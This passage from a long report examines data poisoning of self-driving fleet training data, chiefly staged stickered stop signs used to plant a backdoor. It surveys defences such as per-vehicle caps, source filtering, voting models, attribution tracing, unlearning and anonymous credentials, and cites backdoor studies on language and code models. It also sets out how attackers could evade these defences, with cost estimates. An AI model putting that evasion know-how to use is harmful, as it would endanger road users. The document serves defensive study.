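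Later visits show how a sign changes. Wear builds up over months and stays until somebody replaces the sign, while a staged alteration may appear overnight and be gone the next day. But pranksters also work overnight, road crews clean signs, and a patient attacker can leave a sticker in place for weeks, so timing changes the probability of staging but can't confirm it or rule it out. Suppose attackers are responsible for 1 in 20 stickered signs, and the stickers on those signs are five times as likely as the others to appear suddenly and disappear quickly. When a sticker does both, the chance that an attacker put it there rises from 5% to about 21%.

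Maps can help software label altered signs correctly. *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, lists a lack of map data among the conditions under which a misread sign leads a car to break a traffic rule. In training, labelling software can use a map that shows a stop sign at a junction to identify the sign, even if somebody has stuck something on it. The map has to come from a separate source, because one built from the fleet's own recordings could contain the same false information. It will also miss many temporary signs.

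A road authority's records can show which signs it installed and when. They would expose a fake 80 km/h sign, but they are unlikely to mention a small sticker. An inspector could visit and find fresh glue, but that wouldn't show why someone had applied the sticker.

The training team often doesn't need to know the motive. If the label says "stop sign" and the driver stops, a clip of a stickered stop sign is good training data no matter who put the sticker there, because it teaches the model to stop at such signs. The harm usually comes from a wrong label or a wrong action, and maps and other drivers can help the team find both.

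The hardest case is a clip in which the label and the action are both correct. A driver may have a good reason to pass a stop sign, such as a police officer waving traffic through. If the only stickered signs in the training data appear in clips like this, the model may learn that the sticker means "drive on". Checking any single clip against a map or a witness's account would reveal nothing wrong. The team could find the problem only by looking across the clips and noticing that drivers pass stickered signs too often.

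### The four road-sign attacks again

With all the defences working, the four ways of teaching a fleet to ignore stickered stop signs fare as follows:

| Attack | Do signatures and MACs stop it? | What else can expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Editing files | Yes, once the car has signed them | Comparison with signed raw frames |
| (b) Feeding false pixels into the cable | Yes, if the MAC covers every pixel and the key is secret | Other cameras on the car |
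| (c) Filming a screen | No | Depth measurements |
| (d) Altering real signs | No | Other drivers, maps and inspections |

### Is staging too expensive to matter?

A sceptic might still not worry about attack (d), because staging takes effort and affects only one place. Hallyburton and Pajic describe similar limits on attacks from outside a lidar. Laser spoofing needs precise aiming and timing and must continue for as long as the attacker wants an effect. Objects placed in a scene influence only a small area and tend to exploit the weaknesses of particular models.

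These limits are serious for an attack on a passing car. They matter less in fleet learning, because a recording made at one junction can influence a model that drives cars everywhere, long after the attacker has removed the sticker. The work isn't prohibitive either. An attacker who drives past a stickered sign every five minutes can record 240 clips in 20 hours, or 12 at each of 20 signs, plus travel time between signs. According to Liu and colleagues, a television and a way to mount a phone in front of it are enough for recapture.

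Poisoning training data on a large scale with staged scenes would take a lot of labour. To supply 1% of Rivian's 400,000 daily sequences by driving past altered signs, an attacker would need 4,000 clips a day. At 12 clips an hour, that would take about 42 drivers working eight-hour shifts. Signatures rule out the easier method of editing files with a script, so the attacker would have to send people to real junctions, where other cars may film them.

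It is uncertain whether 240 staged clips would be enough to plant a backdoor in a large driving model, especially since a carmaker might discard many of them or never select them. An attacker working alone would also have to send all 240 from one or a few cars.

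## How does knowing the source of each recording help against staged data?

Signed records let a training team sort clips by vehicle and by place, and by owner if the carmaker keeps that link. The team can then see that 240 clips of stickered stop signs all came from the same car, though it can't tell from the signatures whether somebody staged the scenes. It can limit how much one source contributes, measure that source's effect on the model, or keep its clips separate from the others during training. If the model makes errors later, the team can look for everything else the same source sent. The main way for an attacker to counter these measures is to use more cars.

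### Capping each source

Suppose a fleet has collected 5,000 clips of a rare sign, and five vehicles controlled by an attacker each sent 200 of them. The attacker's 1,000 clips make up 20% of the set. If the carmaker accepts at most two clips of this sign from any one vehicle, only 10 of the attacker's clips remain, along with about 4,000 honest clips, provided few honest vehicles sent more than two. The attacker's share falls to about 0.25%.

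To apply such caps, the carmaker's software would:

1. sort incoming clips into scenarios, such as "stop sign at a junction in daylight";
2. read the vehicle, owner and place from each clip's verified record;
3. count the clips that each vehicle, owner and place has contributed to the scenario;
4. where a count exceeds its cap, keep a random selection and set the rest aside.

Even a small percentage of poisoned data can be enough to compromise a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The number for a driving model may be quite different, but the carmaker should still judge a cap by how many staged clips get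 through. The cap also has to cover the whole dataset, because a limit of two clips per vehicle each month would let the five vehicles contribute 240 clips in two years.

How well a per-vehicle cap works also depends on how finely the software sorts the clips. A cap of two clips per vehicle for all stop signs would throw away a lot of useful data, so a carmaker might allow 50, and an attacker could then make sure that all 50 show stickers. A separate, lower cap on clips of stickered signs would prevent this, but the team would have to know that stickers matter.

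To get 240 clips past a cap of two per vehicle, an attacker needs 120 vehicles. Hardware keys make this harder than opening 120 free email accounts, because each new vehicle identity requires a real car, or at least a certified computer from one. But instead of buying cars, the attacker could pay other owners to drive past the signs, or rent cars that share their data. At $50 a day, 120 one-day rentals would cost $6,000. A cap per owner would block the rentals, because one company owns all the cars, but it would also discard nearly everything that the company's honest customers record.

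A cap on clips per place makes the attacker alter more signs. With a cap of two clips per vehicle and two per sign, 240 clips require 120 vehicles and 120 signs. The place cap also limits attacks that use other people's cars. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign beside a busy road can get hundreds of honest vehicles to record it, each well within its own cap. Most of their drivers will stop, so the attacker would do better with a stickered stop sign that drivers rightly ignore, such as one on the back of a parked lorry. The place cap limits the number of clips of that sign only until the lorry moves.

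A carmaker could also search for cars that seem to be working together, for example because they park at the same address or keep visiting the same signs. But cars belonging to families and delivery companies do this too, and the search requires tracking where people drive, so anonymous ways of enforcing caps would be valuable.

### Testing what each source does to the model

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed using records of origin to filter training data. For each source, the method trains one model on all the data and another without that source's data, then tests both on examples known to be good. If the model trained without that source does better, the method discards the source.

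A single poisoned example may change a model too little to measure, but all the data from one source has a larger effect. The researchers simulated ten honest devices and two hostile ones, which together supplied 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. Without a defence, the attack reduced accuracy by about 20%. The filter began to help once it had 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect removal of the poisoned data. An older method that tested examples individually did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

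The filter didn't always improve accuracy. In a test with 50 examples per device and 10% of the devices hostile, accuracy was 83.4% with the filter and 85.8% without it. When at least half the devices were hostile, the filter didn't help with 100 examples per device, but it still helped with fewer.

Baracaldo and colleagues also described a version for teams with no trusted examples. It divides each source's data randomly between training and testing, so the attacker's examples end up in the test half as well. In their illustration, a simple model should have placed the boundary between two classes at 0, but poison moved it to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the better model disagreed with the attacker's false labels in the test half. When the researchers removed the poisoned source from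 both halves, accuracy rose to 93%. A team can do this only if it knows which examples share a source.

A backdoor would probably get past this filter, because the method is designed for an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. Removing a backdoor attacker's car from the data would not change the score on an ordinary test. The trusted test would have to include stickered stop signs, and nobody would know to include them before an attack. The filter can also undervalue rare but genuine recordings. If one car recorded the fleet's only clip of an overturned lorry, the clip can't improve the score unless the test includes a similar scene.

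This kind of test can also miss two cars working together. If both send the same kind of poisoned clips, removing one car's clips leaves the other's in place, so the model still ignores the sign and both cars appear harmless. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in an idealised setting, such tests fail badly when an attacker duplicates the poison across just two contributors. Baracaldo and colleagues left collusion to future work. For a fleet of 50,000 cars, testing one at a time would mean training the model 50,000 times, and testing every pair would be hopeless because there are about 1.25 billion pairs.

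Later researchers have therefore tried to estimate an example's effect without retraining. *CUPID* (2025) does this for the demonstrations that robots learn from, using a technique called influence functions. It points out that robots pose a difficulty image classifiers don't, because a robot is trained to copy each recorded action, but whether it completes a task depends on a long series of its own actions. A carmaker would likewise have to measure a source's effect over whole simulated drives, not just count how often the model predicts the recorded braking.

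### Separate models that vote

A carmaker can also limit a source's influence without deciding whether the source is honest. It divides the vehicles into, say, 50 groups, trains a separate model on each group's clips and combines the models' predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced this approach for individual training examples, using a hash of each example to choose its group. A carmaker would need to hash the vehicle's identity instead, because hashing each clip would spread 200 clips from one car across about 49 of the 50 groups.

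Suppose *A* models vote "stop" and *B* vote "drive on". A hostile vehicle's clips reach only one model, and at worst they switch that model's vote from "stop" to "drive on". This lowers *A* by one and raises *B* by one, so the gap shrinks by two. With *m* hostile vehicles, each in a different group, the gap is at least *A* − *B* − 2*m*, and "stop" still wins if

*m* < (*A* − *B*) / 2

If the vote is 41 to 9, the gap is 32. Fifteen hostile vehicles can't change the result, and sixteen can at most force a tie. If all 50 models agree, it takes 25 hostile vehicles to force a tie. The number of clips each vehicle sends makes no difference. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains its models on random, overlapping subsets of contributors, and its guarantee depends on the gap in a similar way.

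The guarantees may cover only a small number of changes to the training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* could guarantee at least half of its test results against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images, but on another dataset the figure was only 20. Voting may work better in practice than it is guaranteed to. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 voting copies of a billion-parameter language model after poisoning 10% of the data used to teach it people's preferences. In one set of tests with three targets, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model and at most 1.6% of the time against the vote. The poison had presumably reached most of the 20 models, so the formula above would have guaranteed nothing.

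Voting takes a lot of computing power with large driving models, mainly because a car would have to run all 50 of them several times a second. Each model also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, including about 80 of the 4,000 honest clips of the rare sign, and large models usually do well because they train on a lot of data. A carmaker could avoid running 50 models in the car by using the vote only in the data centre, for example to label clips, and then training a single model on the results. The guarantee would then cover the labels but not the final model.

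Voting works worst for rare events. If only one car ever films an overturned lorry, one model learns from the clip and the other 49 can outvote it, whether the lesson is correct or a false one planted by an attacker. No other vehicle can confirm what happened, so it makes more sense to have a person examine such clips or to recreate the event in simulation.

A staged sign beside a busy road also defeats the grouping. Honest cars from every group record it, and each of them counts towards *m*, so sixteen passing cars could be enough to change the result of the 41-to-9 vote. The carmaker could group clips by region instead, so that the sign affected only one model. Each model would then be trained on the roads of only one region, and an attacker could still affect several models by staging signs in several regions.

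### From a failure back to its source

Suppose that, despite all this, a car with the new model drives through a stickered stop sign. The investigation could go like this:

1. Engineers reproduce the failure.
2. Software ranks the training clips by how much each seems to have contributed to it.
3. The lineage graph links the top clips to the vehicles and places they came from.
4. The team sets aside everything else from those sources and examines it.
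5. The team trains a model without the bad clips and checks that the failure is gone.

There are two main ways to do the ranking in step 2. One uses gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights that each example calls for during training. If a clip and the failure have gradients that point in the same direction, training on the clip made the failure more likely. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles:

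similarity = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|)

If the failure's gradient is (6, 8), a clip with gradient (3, 4) scores 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, and a clip with gradient (4, −3) scores 0. Real gradients have at least millions of numbers, and the software compares them at several points during training.

Rose and colleagues turn these scores for single examples into a score for each contributor. They average only a contributor's highest scores, since an attacker may hide a few poisoned examples among many good ones. If 32 of a car's 1,000 clips are poisoned and score 0.9 while the rest score 0, the car's overall average is only 0.03, but its top 32 clips average 0.9.

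They tested the method on small photographs divided among ten contributors, with between one and four of them hostile. The table gives the share of hostile contributors that the method identified:

| Attack | One hostile | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a visible patch and a false label | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: false labels on one kind of image | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
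| Sleeper Agent: slight pixel changes, correct labels | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| Witches' Brew: slight pixel changes, correct labels | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |

Spreading the poisoned data over more contributors helped the attacker every time. The attack most like a sticker with a false label was the easiest to trace, which is good news for fleets. The two hardest to trace depend on slight pixel changes, which signatures at the sensor should expose if the attacker makes them digitally. But a staged clip can also have a correct label, for example when the driver has a good reason to pass the sign, and such a clip might be just as hard to trace.

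The researchers set their threshold to accuse honest contributors about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, each investigation in a fleet of 50,000 cars would wrongly accuse about 50 owners. Ranking contributors for people to examine may be more useful than accusing them automatically. For Witches' Brew, the contributor ranked first was always an attacker, even in the tests with four attackers, where the threshold caught none.

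A car that sends only accurate recordings can still come under suspicion. If the attacker's clips label stickered stop signs as billboards, a car that films hundreds of real billboards also pushes the model towards the answer "billboard". To tell the two apart, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, add a second score, calculated for a random input with the same label. Real billboards raise both scores, while the attacker's clips raise mainly the first. They designed the method for systems in which each device trains the model itself and sends back an update instead of its recordings.

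The other way to rank the clips is to search for training examples that resemble the failure. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write code. A language model describes what is wrong with the bad code, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model checks each one. In tests with eight attacks, the method missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while a method from 2022 missed between 17% and 89%. Tracing a failure took up to 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files the method found, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

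In one test, it wrongly flagged only 40 of 80,000 clean files, but there were just 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Deleting those 40 files would do no harm, but accusing the people who wrote them would. Similarly, searching a fleet's logs for stop signs with stickers would return every honest clip of one. The team could then use the source records to check whether the clips in which drivers didn't stop came mostly from a few cars.

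Other recent results vary with the method. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compared the model's internal representations to find poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 texts, 5% of them poisoned, with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly on the same task. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), a new method found almost all the relevant poisoned images when they made up 1% of the training set, while methods based on influence functions did poorly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that the result also depends on how the investigator defines the bad behaviour. Asking which clips made the car drive on might produce a different list from asking which clips made it misread the sign. None of these tests involved driving video, so it is unclear which method would suit a fleet.

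An attacker could also misuse the investigation by inventing a report of a failure to cast suspicion on clean data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having a person review reports first. A carmaker could also require the signed log of the drive in which the failure happened, although the attacker could stage the drive too.

### Removing what the attacker sent

Knowing the source is most useful at this stage, because the team can remove clips that the trace missed. Suppose the trace finds 30 bad clips from four of the five hostile vehicles in the earlier example, with no cap applied. If the team removes everything those four vehicles sent, it gets rid of 800 of the attacker's 1,000 clips.

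Knowing the source of each recording might identify only just enough of the staged data to remove its effects. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing removal methods quickly get worse when the team knows less than 80% of the manipulated data. Even training a new model from scratch doesn't solve the problem if unidentified poison stays in the dataset. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which removing part of the attacker's data triggers the harm.

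Retraining from scratch is the most reliable way to remove the effect of clips the team has identified, but it takes a lot of computing. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None matched retraining across the attacks.

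Some methods did well on particular attacks. In one test, 750 poisoned images had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on only the clean images raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. The same approach usually failed against attacks aimed at specific images, even though the model's general accuracy looked fine. Two other methods reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The researchers suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't reverse.

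*MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 falsely labeled examples, but not when removing 5,000. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", still lists poisoning as a case in which existing methods often fail.

A fleet operator may have little need for unlearning, because it trains new versions regularly and can leave the bad clips out of the next one. This works only if the new version doesn't start from the poisoned model's weights or reuse labels that model produced. If the operator used a separate model for each group of vehicles, it would need to retrain only the models whose groups included the hostile cars.

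The team should also consider that the source may be a place rather than a vehicle. If uncompromised cars recorded a staged sign at a busy junction, a trace will lead to dozens of unrelated vehicles. Removing everything they sent would throw away good data, and the sign would still appear in new clips. The team should instead remove the clips recorded at that junction and send somebody to look at the sign.

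### Would tracing deter an attacker?

Some attackers might give up if they expected the carmaker to trace clips back to them. This deterrent works fairly well against an owner who edits recordings, because the edited files carry the signature of the owner's car. If someone stages a scene by putting a sticker on a road sign, the signature identifies the car that recorded the sign but not the person who put the sticker there. The car's owner can say they were just driving past, as an honest owner would.

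One such clip proves very little. If a car passed 20 different stickered signs 12 times each, and nobody else's car had recorded the stickers before, that would be much stronger evidence against its owner. But a cap of two clips per car gives the attacker a reason to use many cars, which avoids this pattern, and Rose and colleagues' results suggest that tracing also gets harder as the poison spreads. The attacker would then need more helpers, though, and any of them might reveal the attack.

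The delay between the recording and the failure also weakens deterrence. A backdoor may go unnoticed for a year, by which time the attacker could have returned the rental car or sold their own. Someone could frame a neighbour by altering signs on the neighbour's route to work. Somebody who poisons a fleet's data also never has to contact the carmaker, whereas the people in the bear-suit fraud had to file insurance claims to get any money, which gave investigators somewhere to start.

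A carmaker that keeps its promise not to link clips to vehicles or owners can't trace a bad clip to either. It can more realistically deter employees, robotaxi operators and companies that sell driving data from staging clips, because it has contracts with them and can find out who was driving on a given shift.

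## Can each vehicle's influence be limited without tracking its driver?

A cap of two clips per vehicle works only if the carmaker can tell when three clips came from the same car. But each clip has a time and a place, so a set of clips from one car also shows where its driver has been. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of GPS positions for a home, a workplace and a kindergarten, which may together identify a person even though each reveals little alone.

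Fox Rothschild's *Can Location Data Truly Be Anonymized* (2021) quotes research in which four random points from someone's movements singled that person out 95% of the time among 1.5 million people. Other studies found similar results with vehicle data. A car that sends two linked clips a week supplies four points in two weeks. *There goes Wally* (2018) examined how to match anonymous points like these to the movement records of tens of millions of people, so anyone who holds such records might be able to identify the driver from the clips.

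Carmakers have mishandled location data before. In December 2024 journalists reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left data on 800,000 electric cars exposed for months. According to Electrek's *Massive data leak at Volkswagen exposes locations of 800,000 EV drivers* (2024), the data showed when a car was parked at home or outside a brothel. Techzine reported that the positions of 460,000 cars were accurate to 10 centimetres, and that reporters found the cars of two politicians even though Cariad had tried to anonymise the data.

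That was an accident, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors of deliberately selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. Insurers can use such data to set rates. The settlement became final in January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026).

### Changing certificates

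Engineers met this conflict earlier in vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which cars broadcast signed messages about their position to nearby cars. If each car used one permanent certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track it. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which show that the holder is a legitimate vehicle without identifying it, and switch to a new one from time to time.

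Capping the number of clips per certificate limits a car's influence only if the car has few certificates. If a car holds 20 at once and the carmaker accepts two clips per certificate, the car can send 40. If it gets only one certificate a week, it can send two clips that week, and only those two can be linked to each other. This requires only ordinary signatures, so it may be the best choice for many fleets.

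However, whoever issues the certificates could record which car got each one. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) divides this knowledge among several authorities. To revoke a misbehaving car's certificates, investigators first ask the authority that issued one of them for a hash of the original request. They take the hash to a second authority, which blacklists the car's long-term certificate without revealing it. Other authorities help link the car's remaining certificates so that receivers can reject them. If all these authorities worked together, they could track any car.

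*Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) warns that revocation may also link a car's expired certificates, and with them all its earlier messages, and considers this unfair to the driver. But a training team would want this link, because it has to find the clips the car sent before anyone noticed a problem.

### Proving only that a car is genuine

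With a group signature, thousands of cars share one public key, but each has its own private key. The training team can verify that a car in the group signed a clip but can't tell which one. In the usual design, a group manager can still identify the signer. Direct anonymous attestation, originally designed for security chips in computers, has no manager who can do this.

Complete anonymity would make poisoning easier, since one attacker could send a thousand clips that seem to come from a thousand cars. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) remark in *How to Win the Clone Wars* that anonymity seems to let people supply false data.

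In some versions of direct anonymous attestation, the car includes a label in each signature, and the team can link two of the car's signatures only if they have the same label. Catarineu and colleagues use this to enforce a cap. To limit each car to two clips a week, the server accepts only the labels "week 30, number 0" and "week 30, number 1". A third clip has to reuse a label, so the server detects the repeat and drops the clip without identifying the car.

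The label can also name a scenario, such as "stop sign with a sticker", which gives each scenario its own cap. The server must check that the label fits the clip, or an attacker could get another allowance by relabeling the same scene. Catarineu and colleagues had this problem with search queries and had to treat trivial spelling variations as the same query.

The system collected data from a few million users of a search engine. Verifying a message took 6.8 milliseconds on one processor core, so checking Rivian's 400,000 daily sequences would take one core about 45 minutes. The system replaced its group keys every three days, which reset every user's allowance. A weekly cap therefore needs keys that last at least a week. A cap on a car's total contribution to a dataset would protect better against a patient attacker, but it would need keys that last as long as the collection does.

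### Two clips a week

Camenisch and colleagues designed a credential that also identifies anyone who exceeds the limit. One of their examples was a car that reports dangerous roads. With a limit of two clips a week, it would work like this:

1. When the car enrols, it and the carmaker jointly create a random seed that only the car knows. The carmaker signs the seed and the car's private key without seeing either.
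2. To send its first clip in week 30, the car feeds the seed, the week and the number 0 into a function whose output looks random. The result is a serial number.
3. The server sends a random number *R*. The car uses it to calculate a tag that contains its identity in disguised form.
4. The car gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a signed seed, that it calculated the serial number and tag correctly for week 30, and that it used the number 0 or 1.
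5. The server checks that the serial number is new, stores it with *R* and the tag, and accepts the clip.
6. The second clip uses the number 1 and gets a serial number that looks unrelated to the first.
7. A third clip has to reuse 0 or 1, so its serial number is already on the server's list. The server rejects the clip and calculates the car's identity from the two tags.
8. In week 31 the car gets two new serial numbers.

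The tag in step 3 is

*E* = *pk* · *F*^*R*

where *pk* is the car's public key and *F* is a secret value that depends on the seed, the week and the number used. A simplified version with ordinary addition, *E* = *pk* + *R* × *F*, shows why two tags reveal the car and one doesn't. Suppose *pk* is 1,234 and *F* is 350. If the server sends *R* = 2, the tag is 1,934, which many other combinations of *pk* and *F* would also give. If the car reuses the same number and the server sends *R* = 5, the tag is 2,984. The tags differ by 1,050 and the values of *R* by 3, so *F* must be 350, and 1,934 − 700 gives 1,234.

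An honest car stays anonymous even if the carmaker's enrolment office and its training team compare their records. An attacker gains nothing by copying the credential to a second computer, because both copies have the same two serial numbers.

A car might also repeat a serial number by accident, for example after its computer resets. Camenisch and colleagues offer a version that exposes a car only if it exceeds a set number of repeats, although the server can still discard each repeated clip. Another extension lets the team calculate all of an exposed car's serial numbers, past and future, so it could find and remove everything the car had sent.

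The mathematics is slow for a busy website. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) instead checks credentials inside a TEE on the server and handles about 13,900 requests a second per core. A fleet that sends 400,000 clips a day averages fewer than five a second, so it hardly needs this speed. The design also assumes that nobody physically attacks the server. In a fleet, the carmaker would own that server, so drivers would have to trust the company not to tap the memory.

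A patient attacker can stay within this cap for months or use more cars, as with other caps. But with these credentials, nobody could link the staged clips afterwards.

### Anonymity that has to last

Someone could store a car's anonymous proofs today and use a quantum computer to link them years later. *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes credentials that a user can present a fixed number of times without anyone linking the presentations. The IETF working group stopped work on them in July 2026 because it couldn't find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the document history of Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) proposes a limited-use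 credential based on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA.

Simpler single-use tokens already have lasting privacy. The car multiplies a token by a random factor, the carmaker signs the result, and the car removes the factor. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that a future quantum computer could forge such tokens but couldn't link a used token to when it was issued, because the random factor hides the token perfectly.

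A carmaker could give each car two of these tokens a week. It would have to change the signing key weekly, or a car could save up tokens for a year and use 104 at once. An attacker could also buy unused tokens from other owners, which is easier than renting their cars.

### Other ways to recognise a car

Anonymous credentials are of little use if something else in the upload identifies the car, as several defences from earlier sections would. A sensor signature comes with a certificate for a specific camera, and a clip that matches the hash-tree roots a car sent while driving must have come from that car. To keep the driver anonymous, a TEE in the car would have to check the camera's signature and replace it with an anonymous one. The car would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the clip belongs to a genuine log, without revealing which one.

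The mobile connection also identifies the car. Catarineu and colleagues sent messages through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. This raised the 95th-percentile delay from 0.23 seconds to about 3 seconds. Those messages were only 16 kilobytes, and a video clip is hundreds of times larger.

The video itself may also reveal which car or driver it came from. Ryan notes that investigators can match pictures to a camera by small differences in its pixels' sensitivity to light. A clip may also show the driver's own street. Catarineu and colleagues assume that the data contains nothing that links one record to another, which is a strong assumption for driving video.

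### Who can link two Apple photographs?

Apple requires that outsiders can't tell whether the same phone took two reference images. Every finished photograph carries the signature of Apple's service instead of the sensor's, so the signature doesn't distinguish one phone from another. Rechsteiner reports that the phone also requests timestamps through Oblivious HTTP, which hides the phone's network address from the timestamp service.

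Apple can still revoke every image from a compromised sensor. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), based on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, reports that the phone sends the sensor's unique hardware identifier to Apple's cloud servers. Apple also receives sensor data, a hash and the result of the check, but not the raw photograph. It presumably keeps some record linking each sensor to its past images, since it couldn't revoke them otherwise.

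Photographers therefore have to trust Apple to keep that record private and use it only for revocation. Apple publishes the cloud software for inspection, but attested software can still keep more data than it should, as Husain and Nguyen showed with two test servers.

In a fleet, the carmaker would take Apple's place, and drivers may want privacy from the carmaker as much as from outsiders. An independent intake service could check each car's signature, apply the caps and pass the clips on without the car's identity. If the training team later found a bad clip, it could ask the service to find the other clips from the same car without naming the car. This would preserve most of the benefits of tracing while protecting drivers' privacy, as long as the service didn't share its records with the carmaker or leak them.

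Ryan's Birthmark Standard splits information between two parties in a similar way. The manufacturer learns which camera is registering a picture but doesn't receive the picture's hash, while the public register stores the hash without the camera's identity. Cameras share tables of keys in groups of more than 1,000, which conceals the individual camera. However, an attacker who extracts one camera's secrets also affects others that use the same tables.

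### What the training team loses

In the earlier example without a cap, a trace found 30 bad clips from four hostile vehicles, and the team removed all 800 clips those vehicles had sent. If the clips were fully anonymous, the team could remove only the 30, leaving the other 770 in the dataset. It could still remove clips by place, because a clip's position doesn't depend on the car's identity, but it could no longer test how the model changes without one car's data, or notice that most of the clips in which drivers ignored a sign came from the same few cars.

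*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard for anonymous software agents, has a similar tradeoff. It supports rate limits but not deny lists or auditing, because both require knowing who misbehaved.

The fleet operator can still train separate models that vote if each credential reveals a group number. With 50,000 cars in 50 groups, each car would share its number with about 1,000 others. In a small town, though, a car might be the only one with its number, which would then identify it.

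Revocation also becomes harder. In Camenisch and colleagues' scheme, the carmaker has to keep updating its public key, and revoked credentials then stop working. This blocks a car's future clips, but its old ones can be found only if it went over its limit. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes one vehicle scheme, PUCA, that gives the driver's privacy absolute priority and has no way to trace a pseudonym to a car. Another, REWIRE, relies on a trusted component inside each vehicle for help with revocation, but an owner who has broken into that component might be able to ignore the revocation order.

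Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* presents tokens that the issuer can revoke by refusing to refund them after use. A carmaker could withhold the refund from a car whose clip is obviously false on arrival, but this wouldn't help with a backdoor discovered a year later.

### One carmaker or many

A carmaker can reasonably object that it gains little from an anonymous protocol, because it built the car, knows who bought it and provides the mobile connection. It also writes the software that would run the protocol, so it could add a hidden identifier at any time. Drivers who don't trust the carmaker therefore can't rely on cryptography it installed. Weekly pseudonyms and strict rules about who may look up a car might be enough for drivers who do trust it. A robotaxi company has even less reason to hide which of its own cars made a recording, although it still has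 to protect its passengers' privacy.

Even an honest company can be hacked, employ someone dishonest, go bankrupt and sell its data, or receive a government demand for it. Catarineu and colleagues give these risks as reasons not to keep linked records. Anonymous credentials would let a carmaker like Tesla, which promises not to link fleet-learning clips to vehicles, keep that promise and still limit each car's contribution.

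The case for anonymity is much stronger when recordings leave the company that made the car. If several carmakers pool their clips, or a developer buys dashcam video from the public, the recipients don't need to know who the drivers are, and a permanent pseudonym would let every recipient track each car. But recipients also have more reason to cap each vehicle's influence, because they know less about the contributors than a carmaker knows about its customers.

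The companies in such a pool would have to share their lists of used serial numbers, or a car could send its two clips a week to each of them. Paying drivers for their clips by bank transfer would also identify them to whoever makes the payment.

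## What do regulators require, and what do fleet operators do today?

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in Europe or Japan must first show an approval authority that it protects the vehicle against cyberattacks. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets this requirement for cars, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. It doesn't cover warehouse or household robots. It also doesn't bind the United States, Canada or China, which CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* lists as outside the 1958 agreement on which such regulations are based.

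The authority certifies the company's security management for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, it then checks the company's risk assessment and tests a sample of the protections. The company must report on new attacks at least once a year. An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment has to consider, along with measures against them. It doesn't mention training data, but several of its threats resemble the four ways of teaching a fleet to ignore stickered stop signs:

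| Attack | Closest threat in the annex | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Editing files in the car | Falsified driving data, altered event logs | Access control |
| (a) Editing files in the data centre | Staff abusing their access, intruders | Security controls on the servers |
| (b) Feeding false pixels into the cable | Added hardware that intercepts data | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |
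| (c) Filming a screen | Manipulating what a sensor collects | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |
| (d) Altering real signs | None | None |

The match for (c) is debatable. The annex's example is a magnet placed near a magnetic gearbox sensor, which makes a working sensor measure a false field. A screen in front of a camera has much the same effect. But a sticker on a road sign touches no part of the car, and the regulation defines cyber security as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components.

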